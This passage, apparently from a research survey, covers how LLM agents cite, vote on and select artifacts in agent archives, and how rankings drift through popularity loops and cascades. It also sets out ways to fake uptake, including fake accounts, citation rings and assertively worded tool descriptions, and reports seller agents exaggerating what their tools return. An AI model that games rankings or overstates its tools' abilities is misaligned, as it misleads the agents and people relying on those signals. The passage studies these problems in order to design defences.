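The models had probably seen many of these papers in training, so they might have recognized the wording and recalled which papers people cite. As a test, each of the eleven models rewrote all 120 titles and abstracts, and GPT-5 mini repeated the task with each rewritten set. Four of the sets kept the meaning but almost none of the original phrases. With these, GPT-5 mini's preferences correlated with its original ones at 0.96 to 1.00, after correcting for noise. The two lowest correlations, about 0.92, came from rewrites that had changed the meaning.

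In another test, the researchers moved each title and abstract to a different record, with a different surname, year and set of competitors. The preference followed the text almost completely. Overall, the content of the papers explained about 90% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences. Repeating the swap with GPT-4.1 mini gave a similar result.

The invented surname and year explained about 5%, mostly because of the surname, which carried no information about the paper. Names also mattered in an earlier experiment, *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026), which changed only the authors' pseudonyms in lists of references. GPT-4o chose papers with male names more often than the same papers with female names, except when the lists contained equal numbers of male and female names.

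The models favored papers on the core methods of distillation and neglected papers on its applications. Their favorites included a paper about imitating the internal features of a larger model, while a paper about detecting objects in three dimensions was among their least favored. If models citing work in an archive had a similar preference, a sound paper on an application could receive few citations from any of them.

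### The comparison with experts

To test whether any competent reader of these abstracts would prefer the same papers, Alemohammad and colleagues gave 53 of the prompts to eight researchers who knew the field. The tenth of papers that the experts picked most often received 18.9% of their citations, against 18.7% for random picks. On the same prompts, the models' top tenth received between 24.5% and 31.9%. The experts only selected papers, while the models also wrote text around their citations, but the models' preferences were about as strong when they only selected papers.

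One person completed 41 of the 53 prompts on the human side of this comparison, so the human data provide little evidence about whether experts share preferences. Pooling people with strong but different preferences could also make them look indifferent, although the main participant's choices looked random even when analyzed alone. Each paper appeared only about 13 times, so the test could have missed a weak preference. The researchers estimate that the experts' preference could be up to 7.5% as strong as the average model's, but this is a rough bound, not a formal confidence limit.

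The result also doesn't make the experts a standard for good citing. When the researchers split the prompts into halves, the experts' preferences in one half barely correlated with those in the other (0.03). Random citations contain no information about which papers are correct. The experts may have chosen carefully to suit each list, or they may have chosen almost arbitrarily, since they had no argument to write and all 30 papers were on the same topic.

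### Two explanations for the shared preference

Alemohammad and colleagues allow two explanations. The models may have absorbed a consensus from their training data about which research people cite, or they may have reached similar judgments about what a citable paper looks like. If the models learned the consensus from the meaning of the papers, paraphrasing would not remove it.

If the models absorbed a consensus, their citations partly repeat the human citations they learned from, so adding human and model citations together counts the same opinions twice. If the models formed their own judgment, their citations could add new evidence, but each additional model would add little.

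The study did not measure whether the favored papers were more correct than the neglected ones. The models' shared preference could therefore reflect a common skill, a common mistake, or a taste for certain topics. Repeating the experiment with artifacts that have passed or failed an external check would show whether the models prefer the correct ones and how often they are wrong about the same artifacts.

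### Rounds with model-written papers

An archive for agents gradually fills with agents' own work. To imitate this, Alemohammad and colleagues ran twelve rounds with eight of the models, adding the 120 papers from each round to the pool for the next. They left out the Claude models, which did not reliably stay within the citation limit over repeated rounds. The lists remained random, so a citation did not make a paper more likely to appear again. This ruled out preferential attachment, in which items with many links gain new ones faster.

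By the last round, the pool contained 1,440 papers, including the original 120. When a real paper appeared in a list, the models now cited it 63% of the time on average, up from 33% in the first round, and one model reached 92%. Random choice would have kept the rate at about 32%. But the average list now contained only 2.4 real papers, so the share of all citations that went to real papers fell from 100% to 15.6%.

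Competition for the ten places explains part of the rise. The researchers compared the same real paper across different lists in the same round. Each additional real paper in a list lowered that paper's chance of being cited by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Two equally good artifacts can therefore have different rates of use if the archive usually displays one of them beside papers that the models prefer.

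The models agreed much less about papers that models had written. The correlation between their citation rates was 0.68 for real papers but 0.20 for generated ones, although each model still had clear preferences among the generated papers. By the formula, the eight models' preferences were worth about 1.4 independent ones for real papers and 3.3 for generated papers. The lower agreement is encouraging for archives of agents' work, but the generated papers were short reviews and position pieces, not reports of experiments. Models might agree more about agents' papers that differ in substance.

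### Popular papers and missing criticism

In ordinary use, models can also draw on what they remember about a paper's reputation. In the citation-replacement experiment by Liu and colleagues, the models' references generally had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the human authors' references of the same type. The gap was largest for supporting citations and much smaller for contrasting ones, where two models chose less-cited papers than the humans did (0.78 and 0.88 times as many citations). The papers the models chose as contrasting citations were also 1.6 to 3.3 years older.

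The researchers found only 40% to 82% of the references in their database, depending on the model, and many of the missing ones were garbled or invented. Models may cite famous papers more accurately, which would make the comparison overstate their preference for those papers. But the gap remained in passages where every model had at least one identifiable reference, so this probably doesn't explain all of it.

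Naser found an even larger difference in an audit of ten models. Among the references Naser confirmed as real, the median citation count was between 359 and about 1,132, depending on the model, while the medians for the four fields were between 50 and 100. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the prompts asked for "influential" or "seminal" work and the field medians include many rarely cited papers. The comparison by Liu and colleagues is more informative because it compares the models' choices with those of human authors in the same passages.

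If models cite a paper partly because many people have already cited it, their citations repeat the earlier count rather than add separate evidence. However, models largely avoid one source of dependence among human citations, which is authors citing themselves or their direct collaborators. In Liu and colleagues' data, human authors did this in 7% to 10% of cases, while the models chose work by those authors or their collaborators in no more than 1.6%.

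Further checks also found a shortage of criticism in the models' citations. A second LLM judge classed 5% to 10% of them as contrasting, a lower share than the first judge had found, and three human annotators found less criticism in GPT-5.1's versions than in the originals. Live web search made almost no difference to GPT-5.1's share of contrasting citations, which was 10.9% without search and 10.2% with it on a sample in which a third of the human citations were contrasting.

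When agents rarely write criticism down, its absence is weaker evidence that an artifact is correct. Suppose that agents criticize wrong artifacts in 20% of exposures and correct ones in 4%. Ten exposures without criticism then multiply the odds that an artifact is correct by (0.96/0.80)¹⁰, or about 6.2. If the agents write down only half of their criticisms, the rates fall to 10% and 2%, and ten exposures without written criticism multiply the odds by only 2.3. If they turn the other half into supporting citations, wrong artifacts also gain undeserved citations. These calculations treat the agents as independent. If every model tends to avoid criticizing, adding more models won't supply the missing criticism.

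### Making the evidence more separate

An archive can start by combining the judgments of all agents that run the same model into one. Suppose that 98 of 100 agents run one model and always make the same mistakes, while the other two each run a different model, with unrelated errors. A simple average over the 100 agents is about as informative as 1.04 independent judgments. Averaging within each model first, then across the three models, is as informative as three.

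Whether citations count as separate evidence may depend more on what the agents do with an artifact than on which model they run. Eleven models that read only the same abstract rely on the same evidence. If two copies of one model run the artifact's code on different data and check the results with different tests, each has a new chance to find an error, so their evidence is partly separate. This is another reason to record traced use and the outcome of external checks as well as citations.

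Archive operators could also measure the dependence directly by taking a sample of artifacts with external checks and calculating how often different models use the same incorrect artifacts. Where no check exists, Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They show a model a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that accept both share an error.

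Without using the correct answers, this method established that at least 11% of jointly accepted claims were false in the comparison where up to 37% were. It can't detect an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so models that never contradict themselves may still share many errors.

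## How early popularity and ranking distort the signal over time

Even agents that run unrelated models can end up using the same artifacts if the archive ranks search results by use. An artifact that gets a few early uses, perhaps because it was the first on its topic or because its author arranged them, moves up the results. More agents then see it, and some use it, which raises its count again. An equally good artifact that missed those early uses stays further down, where few agents see it. AgentRxiv avoids this loop because it ranks papers by their similarity to the query, but an archive that treats use as a measure of quality has an obvious reason to rank by it.

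### How equal artifacts drift apart

The standard model of this loop is preferential attachment. In its simplest form, the probability that the next use goes to artifact i is

P(i) = (k(i) + δ) / Σ (k(j) + δ)

Here k(i) is the number of times artifact i has already been used, the sum runs over all artifacts, and δ is a constant that gives unused artifacts a chance of being used. Suppose A and B are equally good, both start with no uses, and δ is 1. The table shows one possible run.

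| Use | A's uses so far | B's uses so far | Chance that A gets this use | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 67% | A |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 75% | B |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 60% | A |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 67% | A |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 71% | A |

A now leads by five uses to one, and on average it will get 75 of the next 100. Under the rule, 57% of runs are split 5 to 1 or wider after six uses, compared with 22% if a coin toss decided each use. After 100 uses, one of the two artifacts has at least 75 of them in about half of all runs. With coin tosses, that would happen less than once in a million runs.

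A ranked list can favor the leader even more strongly. In Wang's experiment on tool choice, two small models picked the first of two identical tools about 86% of the time. If an archive always listed the more used artifact first and agents behaved like those models, the artifact used first would have an 84% chance of staying ahead forever.

A better artifact can catch up, but slowly. Suppose that agents use a correct artifact in 60% of exposures and a wrong one in 30%, and that exposure follows the rule above. If the wrong artifact starts with nine uses and the correct one with none, and both grow at their average rates, they will have 99 uses each after about 465 exposures. Most artifacts will never get that many exposures, so the head start would often decide the ranking.

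Chacko, Park and colleagues (2025), in *An agent-based model of citation behavior*, simulated the process on a larger scale, with simple programs standing in for authors. The simulation started with about 492,000 papers and added 3% more each year for 30 years. The programs chose each new paper's references by some mix of popularity, recency and "fitness", a fixed number that represented quality. Fitness mattered most, although papers that started with many citations kept an advantage. This result is probably too optimistic for an archive, because the programs could see each paper's fitness directly. Real agents have to infer quality, and may do so partly from popularity.

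### When agents follow one another

In an information cascade, each agent sensibly follows earlier agents and ignores its own evidence. Suppose half of all artifacts are correct, and each agent runs a quick test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Agents can see whether earlier agents used the artifact, but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, an agent goes by its own test.

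The first two agents' tests pass, so both use the artifact. The third agent's test fails, but it can infer that the first two passed. Two passes outweigh one failure, leaving odds of 7 to 3 that the artifact is correct, so the third agent uses it too. The fourth agent learns nothing from that choice, because the third would have used the artifact whatever its test showed. The fourth and every later agent are therefore in the same position as the third, and they use the artifact whatever their own tests show.

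Under these assumptions, about 16% of wrong artifacts set off a cascade of use, and about 16% of correct ones set off a cascade of rejection. A record of 100 uses in a row provides only as much evidence as two passed tests, so the artifact has about an 84% chance of being correct. If all 100 agents had acted on their own tests, the majority would almost certainly have been right. A cascade of rejection leaves no record unless the system logs which agents were shown the artifact.

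The classic test of social influence on people is the Music Lab experiment, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

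In the first version of the experiment, the site arranged the songs in a random grid. In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the group that saw no counts, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than it would have if listeners had chosen independently. In the second version, the site listed the songs in order of downloads, and both the inequality and the variation grew. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

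Salganik and colleagues say this behavior resembles information cascades but is not identical to them, because their visitors chose among many songs. The experiment also defined a song's quality as its popularity among listeners who saw no download counts. It therefore showed that success can differ from independent taste, which is not the same as correctness. Listeners also had no equivalent of the unit tests that expose bad code, so the popularity loop may be weaker where agents have such tests.

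A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed 12,207 participants false download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

### A network of agents that choose whom to hear

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) looked for similar effects among agents. They gave each agent one of five passages related to a question, so the agents had to exchange information. At each step, a program paired senders with receivers, and each sender wrote a paragraph to persuade its receiver to work with it. The receiver then accepted or refused, and decided how much text, how many rounds of exchange and how much reasoning effort to allow. The paper describes a testbed of 100 agents, but its default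 settings would produce only about 54, because a run starts with four agents and has a 50% chance of adding one at each of 100 steps.

Each network mixed two types of agent. When the types differed only in their model, agents with the stronger model generally became more central, meaning they sent more communication relative to what they received. GPT-4.1 agents gained more influence than GPT-4.1 mini agents, for example, and closed models generally gained more than open ones. When the types had different roles, the roles mattered more than the models. Explainers gained more influence than Verifiers, and agents arguing for a position gained more than agents arguing against it. This generally held even when the less favored role had the stronger model, so agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could become more central than agents running Gemini 3.5 Flash.

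The program helped create this attachment by choosing which type of agent to put forward in proportion to the communication that type had already accumulated, plus a baseline for each agent. With the default settings, past communication accounts for about four-fifths of the weight by the end of a run. Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that visibility and the agents' decisions jointly shaped the network. The agents' decisions probably determined which type benefited.

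Those decisions also had little to do with correctness. Receivers were instructed to judge a sender's reliability by how persuasive and confident its pitch was, which is close to telling them to choose by fluency. They also saw the sender's role and model name, so the stronger models may have benefited from their reputations. The experiment shows that agents will form a hierarchy based on such cues, but it doesn't show that they can recognize good information.

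The researchers then froze the finished networks and let the agents communicate for five more rounds on 50 questions. When the central agents were more reliable, correct answers spread and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) became rarer. When they were less reliable, the reverse happened. Hallucinations from agents at the edge often stayed there. All the agents in this test ran the same model, so differences in reliability presumably came from their roles.

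In a last experiment, Zhang and Krishnamurthy reduced the weight of messages sent from the favored role to the other role. This modestly improved accuracy when the favored agents were less reliable, and gradually lowered it when they were more reliable. They found the same pattern in a debate task where an LLM judge graded the answers. They plot these effects without listing exact figures. They also conclude that strengthening attachment helps when reliable agents are central, but the experiment only compared the original level of attachment with lower ones.

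Ranking an archive by use could therefore help or harm, depending on whether the most used artifacts are more often correct. Repeating the process with new archives would not necessarily reveal a bad ranking. Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that, under certain assumptions, each type's share of communication settles at the same value regardless of how the run begins. If fluent but wrong artifacts have an advantage of this kind, they could rank above correct ones in every archive, whereas the luck that separated A from B would favor different artifacts each time.

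### Votes on Moltbook

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected about 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days of Moltbook, a social network for agents. No upvotes were given to 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments. Posts received about 3.2 million upvotes and only 19,340 downvotes. Downvotes therefore made up about 0.6% of votes on posts, compared with a typical 10–20% of votes on Reddit, the human site that Moltbook imitates. With so few downvotes, readers can't use vote counts to tell a bad post from one that nobody noticed.

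Upvotes had almost no correlation with a post's length (0.06) and a modest one with its number of comments (0.32). Zerhoudi and colleagues think the correlation with comments probably reflects a loop, in which early upvotes move a post up the feed, where it attracts comments and then more upvotes. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and an interesting post could attract both comments and upvotes without a loop. The correlation also accounts for only about 10% of the variation in upvotes. They cite better evidence for such loops from a 2013 experiment on people, in which a single upvote made later upvotes 32% more likely.

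They attribute the missing votes to the agents' instructions, which didn't include upvoting as an explicit step. Every 30 minutes, an agent on Moltbook fetches a checklist from the site and follows it. Until about March 1, the checklist included reading the feed and considering whether to post or comment, but the advice to upvote good posts was only in a separate reference file. Other rule changes had large effects. For example, when the site limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell by 88%.

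The evidence on upvoting itself is much weaker. After upvoting became a checklist step, the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with upvotes fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. The data cover just four days after the change, so the new posts had little time to collect votes, and the same redesign cut the number of posts by almost half. Agents had also cast millions of upvotes before the change. The missing step may explain some of the silence, but these figures don't show that it explains most of it.

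Zerhoudi and colleagues compared votes with features such as length and links, but not with whether posts were correct, so their conclusion that the votes carry no signal goes too far. Votes could track correctness and still be unrelated to length. The low correlation with length is slightly reassuring, because it means that agents did not simply reward long posts. It is more worrying that the ten authors with the most content that an automatic classifier labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes.

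*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyzed more than 4 million Moltbook posts and found many of the same statistical regularities as in human communities, so the network is not just noise. But in *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) cite analyses suggesting that many of the accounts may share a single network origin and that people often trigger the posts. Some of the votes may therefore come from far fewer independent sources than there are accounts. Voting also takes an agent no effort, unlike building on a source.

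Popularity can also change what agents produce. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month. After their posts received many upvotes, agents posted more, and their writing moved further from the character described in their profiles. Earlier work that Brach and colleagues review also found that agents shifted toward the kinds of content that received upvotes. These findings are observational, so something else, such as a change in an agent's instructions, could have caused both the popular post and the later drift. If the drift is a response to approval, though, an archive that displays use counts may gradually fill with work resembling whatever was popular early on, and ranking the artifacts more fairly would not undo that.

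### Errors that outlive their correction

A correction usually reaches only the artifact where the error began. Suppose two papers copy a wrong number, two more copy it from each of those, and so on for five generations. The number then appears in 62 more papers, only two of which cite the original. A warning attached to the original may reach readers of those two, but the other 60 keep their reuse counts and their places in the ranking, and continue to attract citations.

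In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced how human researchers cited the claim that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, accumulates abnormally in the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg collected all 242 papers in a medical database that addressed the claim and classified each of the 675 citations among them as supportive, neutral or critical.

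The analysis centered on ten of the papers that reported relevant data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim and received 94% of the citations to the ten. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Two of those six came from the same laboratory as the four, so the bias seems to have been against the findings and not the researchers. Later authors left out the critical data, though no paper had refuted it.

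Papers without new data then amplified the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, chains of citations that lead from one paper to another, and found that 63% of them passed through a single review article. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive paths 777-fold. Some papers changed what their sources had reported. Three cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found no β amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two. Ten years later, those three citations were part of 7,848 supportive paths. Other papers presented their sources' hypotheses as fact.

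To test whether the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every paper that supported the claim also acknowledged the critical evidence available at the time. In this network, five of the six neglected papers became authorities, by a measure similar to those used to rank web pages. The simulation shows that which papers became authorities depended on which evidence authors left out, though it doesn't establish that the claim was false.

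One claim about one disease is a small sample, but other studies have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of studies on surgery for cancer that has spread to the lungs, in which supporters of the operation cited one another heavily and an article questioning it received two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces two sets of claims, one about food and one about water, through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents, looking for citation chains that end in a document that either gives no source for the claim or doesn't contain it.

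This problem could be worse in archives for agents. Agents publish faster than people, and the models that Liu and colleagues tested wrote fewer contrasting citations than human authors did. A popular summary could also have the same effect as Greenberg's review article.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for the loop is to show some artifacts at random. An archive could reserve one of the ten places in each set of search results for a randomly chosen artifact that fits the query. Many of these places would go to weaker work. The method is also slow, since giving each of 1,000 suitable artifacts ten random exposures would take about 10,000 searches. But the responses would show how agents treat artifacts chosen without regard to popularity.

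Scoring artifacts by uses per exposure removes the advantage of being shown more often. It requires a full log of exposures, including positions, and leaves more uncertainty about rarely shown work. For a use rate of 60%, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about 5 percentage points after 100 exposures and 11 after 20. An archive should also compare any concentration of uses with what random choice would produce. Alemohammad and colleagues point out that, in their recursive rounds, even a selector with no preferences concentrates its citations as the pool grows.

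Dividing uses by exposures does not correct for a cascade, because every exposure in a cascade leads to a use. To prevent one, the archive would have to hide earlier choices or publish the test results behind them. Hiding earlier choices makes individual agents less accurate. In the example with tests that are right 70% of the time, an agent that joins a cascade decides correctly about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for an agent on its own. But the majority of 21 agents that decide separately would be right 97% of the time if their errors were unrelated. An archive could therefore help later agents decide better by hiding the counts from the first 21 agents that see an artifact, then showing everyone else the result.

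Another option is to let old uses decay. With a half-life of 30 days, an artifact with 40 uses from 90 days ago is credited with 5, so it would rank below one with 6 uses today. In the simulation by Chacko and colleagues, a preference for recent work helped papers that started with few citations. Decay suits results that go out of date, such as scores on an old version of a benchmark, but a correct proof stays correct. A short half-life could also bury ideas that need time, such as the failed GitSwarm design that another worker revived two days later. Decay also doesn't stop the loop if the leading artifact stays at the top and keeps collecting new uses.

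For errors, the archive can pass each retraction down to the artifact's descendants, but this risks marking too many of them. In GitSwarm's programming runs, where most contributions end up in the winner's ancestry, retracting one early commit could cast doubt on much of the later work, even if little of it relied on the faulty part. *Micropublications* proposes a format in which authors cite individual claims instead of whole papers, so readers can trace each claim to the data behind it. In a family of 62 descendants like the one above, if only 30% of the links depended on the faulty claim, the error would affect between one and two artifacts on average. Agents would have to record those links accurately, which takes more work than listing sources.

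Retractions can also be wrong. *Propagation of errors in citation networks* examines a paper on cell death that *Nature* published in 2012 and retracted in 2014, after several groups failed to reproduce its findings. Two later papers, by researchers unconnected with either side, suggest that the findings may have been right. An archive that had automatically withdrawn every descendant of the retracted paper could have discarded sound work. It would be safer to mark the descendants as unconfirmed and rerun their external checks, starting with the most used. However, the reruns would use the archive's resources, and many summaries have no check to rerun.

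## How uptake can be faked, and how scores can resist it

Popularity can distort an archive's rankings even when every agent is honest. When a high rank brings computing credits, customers or reputation, some authors will also distort the rankings on purpose. The table lists four ways to raise a score without improving the work.

| Method | What the party controls | Scores that rise | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
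| Fake identities that cite one artifact | Many accounts and what they publish | Use counts and PageRank | Almost nothing if publishing is free |
| A group whose members cite one another | The members' own source lists | Use counts, PageRank and EigenTrust | Citations owed in return, and the risk that someone notices the pattern |
| Splitting one piece of work into many | How the author packages the work | The author's total uses and share of credit | A little extra writing |
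| Text written to be selected | Title, description and wording | Exposures, and any score based on use | A few sentences |

Splitting one piece of work into several publications distorts even careful ways of dividing credit. Suppose a later result needs one experiment by X and one by Y, and X published its experiment in five pieces. X then gets five uses and Y gets one. PageRank divides the credit equally among the six sources, so X gets five sixths of it. The Shapley value gives the same answer, because removing any of the six makes the result fail. An archive can avoid this by grouping each author's sources before it divides the credit, but it has to know which sources share an author.

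### Five empty artifacts

In the example with artifacts A and B, two artifacts (C and D) build on A, and both pass an external check. Three others (E, F and G) build on B, and only E passes. Suppose someone with five accounts now publishes five empty artifacts that each cite only B.

| Score | A | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use count | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| PageRank (basic score = 1) | 2.7 | 3.55 | 7.8 |
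| PageRank with trust only from checked work | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Ordinary PageRank gives every artifact a basic score, so each empty artifact has something to pass on to B. In the last row, only C, D and E have a basic score, because they passed a check. A gets 0.85 from each of C and D, while B gets 0.85 from E alone. The empty artifacts have no score to pass on, so even five thousand of them would add nothing to B.

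A party that wants to promote B now has to influence checked work. If two trivial artifacts that cite B pass an easy check, B's score rises to 2.55 and overtakes A's. The archive therefore has to choose checks that are hard to pass with worthless work. The party can also persuade a trusted author, such as C's, to list B as a second source. C's credit then divides equally between A and B, which tie at 1.275. Sound work scores nothing if it has no check and no checked artifact builds on it, directly or through others.

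A score based on users' results has a similar weakness. B's smoothed success rate was 2/5, compared with 3/4 for A. Seven trivial artifacts that build on B and pass would raise B's rate to A's.

### Citation rings

Authors can form a citation ring without fake accounts. Suppose five authors each publish one artifact a month and cite the other four authors' artifacts from the month before. Every artifact except the newest five gets four uses, and the PageRank of the oldest approaches 6.7 even if nobody outside the ring uses any of them. If trust came only from checked work, all the artifacts would score zero unless some had passed a check.

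Human journals have formed similar citation rings. In 2013 Thomson Reuters excluded four Brazilian journals from its impact-factor rankings after they printed articles with hundreds of references to one another's papers. Rings are harder to identify when the extra citations are spread thinly, as they were in Italy after the 2011 rules, because researchers in a small field also cite one another for good reasons.

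Rings are especially dangerous for scores that pass trust between agents. Suppose honest agents give 1% of their trust to a ring whose members trust only one another. Trust flows into the ring and never leaves, so the ring ends up with all of it in the recursive calculation. If 15% of the trust instead returns to known honest agents at every step, the ring's share settles at about 5%.

Chang and colleagues rank models without such an anchor. Their calculation starts by trusting every model equally and uses no outside check, although blind judging would make a collusion ring difficult to run.

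### Text written to be selected

Changing a tool's description may be the easiest way to fake uptake, since it needs no accounts or accomplices. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of tools that did the same thing, edited one description, and ran every test with the tools in both orders. Adding one assertive sentence made both GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B use the edited tool more than seven times as often as the other. Combining several edits raised the ratio to more than eleven.

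Across ten models, tools with assertively worded descriptions had a correct usage rate of 81.8%, compared with 7.3% for tools with their original descriptions. Much of this advantage disappeared when both descriptions had been edited, with assertive wording scoring 36.8% and a combination of edits scoring 38.3%. If every author uses assertive wording, it gives little advantage to anyone but still hides real differences between tools.

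In an exploratory test, Wang found that adding invented statistics and endorsements to sales language barely changed a tool's share of choices (−2 percentage points). A "Sponsored" label reduced the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of five models, so disclosure can help, but only if the platform knows which descriptions are advertising.

In those experiments, researchers wrote the descriptions. In *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote them for real tools that fetch data from Amazon or Instagram. On each platform, ten tools competed to answer 360 questions. The researchers had run every tool in advance, so they knew which ones could answer each question. Each tool had a seller agent whose only objective was to get the tool selected more often. The seller agent saw a sample of its tool's output, all the current descriptions and how many times buyer agents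 had chosen each tool. Buyer agents saw only the descriptions.

Over 19 rounds of rewriting their tool descriptions, sellers running each of five models claimed more and more, including data that their tools usually failed to return. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild, and the buyers' success rate ended no more than seven points below where it started. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied popular descriptions until the buyers could barely tell the tools apart and chose the first one in the list for 61% to 79% of questions. On Amazon, the buyers' success rate fell from 88–89% to 29–31%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. Between a quarter and two fifths of the choices went to tools that could answer almost nothing.

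Even mild exaggeration made usage a poorer guide to quality. In five of the eight combinations of platform and mildly exaggerating model, the most capable tool lost at least ten points of its share, mostly to other capable tools. Usage counts can therefore become less accurate before buyers' results noticeably worsen. As in Wang's experiments, the buyers could not drop a useless tool, so the damage might be smaller in an archive.

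In a shorter rerun, Gemini exaggerated only mildly when an added instruction limited it to claiming what the tool returned. But a seller's owner writes its instructions and may leave that one out. Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms publish what each tool has actually returned beside its description. An archive could do the same with execution logs and test results, which are harder to inflate than an abstract.

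Authors have less control when a search engine first selects what a model will see. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected about 468,000 citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days, mostly in answers about home internet service. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions, a common recommendation for attracting AI citations, had 18% more citations than pages without one. But this difference disappeared among pages of the same website, so it was probably due to the popularity of the sites that had these blocks.

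Within a site, pages had 14% to 16% more citations for each standard deviation increase in how closely their title or best paragraph matched users' questions. Differences in what ChatGPT's own search retrieved explained 32% of the variation in citations within sites, while page properties explained only 2.8%. These results are correlational, but they suggest that standard formatting tricks do little and that an author could gain exposure by writing for likely queries, whether or not the work is correct.

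### Owners, fees and deposits

An archive can limit the effect of fake identities by counting all artifacts from one owner as a single user. The five empty artifacts would then add one use to B instead of five. This only works if the archive knows who owns each account. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2026) proposes an identity that ties an agent's program and settings to a verified user. In one test of the prototype, an agent needed 39 to 48 seconds to prove that it was running its registered program, but others could check the proof in less than a tenth of a second. Such a proof can't show whether five real owners have agreed to cite one another.

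The archive could apply a similar discount to agents that share a base model, though it would lose some evidence from copies that test an artifact on different data.

Fees and deposits make each fake more expensive. Let g be the value of one fake citation to the author, c the publishing fee, s a deposit that the author loses if caught, and p the probability of being caught. Faking pays only if

g > c + p × s

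With a fee of 1 and a deposit of 50, the archive has to catch more than 18% of fake citations worth 10 each to make them unprofitable. It could instead raise the fee above 10, but honest authors would have to pay that too.

Zhang and colleagues tested trusted starting points and deposits in simulations where dishonest agents recommended one another. Within one topic, the attack success rate was 14.1% when agents chose their partners at random, without a reputation system. EigenTrust lowered the rate to 3.9% when trust started from known honest agents, but raised it to 23.0% when trust started equally from everyone.

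In a harder test, the attackers earned a good reputation for writing code and then provided bad security reviews. With a single reputation for all topics, their coding record also counted in their favor as reviewers, and the attack success rate rose to 37.6%, compared with 21.8% for random choice. Archives should therefore be careful about trusting an author in one kind of work because of their record in another, since an author whose proofs always pass a proof checker may still write poor literature summaries.

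The researchers' own system reduced the rate to 2.9%, mainly by confiscating deposits when there was verified evidence of fraud. Without that penalty, the rate was 33.3%. But the system had a false-positive rate of 55%, which is far too high for an archive that fines offenders. When only a quarter of the bad reviews produced verified evidence, the attack was still slightly profitable.

### Rules that remove the motive

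Agents that compete for rank have a reason not to cite their closest rivals, and ignoring self-citations doesn't solve this. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models grade one another's answers and excluded each model's grades of its own answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, peer grades correlated with accuracy at 0.90, compared with 0.54 for self-grades. Excluding self-grades removed a real bias, but a model could still have moved up the ranking by giving its nearest rival a low grade, a possibility the study did not test.

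Strategyproof peer selection uses rules under which no participant can improve its own rank by changing its reports. One such rule divides the authors randomly into two groups, then selects winners in each group using only citations from the other, so an author's citations can't affect its own chance of winning.

The rule discards citations within each group, which are about half of the total. If each group has one winner, the rule also passes over one of the two best authors almost half the time, when both land in the same group. It removes the motive for an author acting alone to mislead, but authors in different groups can still agree to cite each other, and fake accounts remain useful.

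### Paying for informative reports

Peer prediction rewards participants according to how informative their reports are about other participants' reports. An archive could ask agents that have tried an artifact whether it worked, then reward them this way without knowing the right answer. Rewarding simple agreement would fail because everyone could answer "yes" every time.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, introduced a method called correlated agreement, which subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. In the simple version that *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) describes, agents X and Y both report on artifacts 1 and 2, and X receives

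payment = [x₂ = y₂] − [x₂ = y₁]

Here x₂ is X's report on artifact 2, and y₁ and y₂ are Y's reports on the two artifacts. Each bracket equals 1 if the reports match and 0 if they don't. X's score therefore rises when X and Y agree about the same artifact and falls when X's report on one artifact matches Y's report on the other.

Suppose half of all artifacts work, and each agent's test is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two honest agents agree about the same artifact when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. They agree half the time across two unrelated artifacts, so the average payment is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. The table compares this with other strategies.

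| What both agents report | Agreement on the same artifact | Agreement across artifacts | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own test results | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| "Works" every time | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Coin flips | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| "Works" if the text is longer than the median | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

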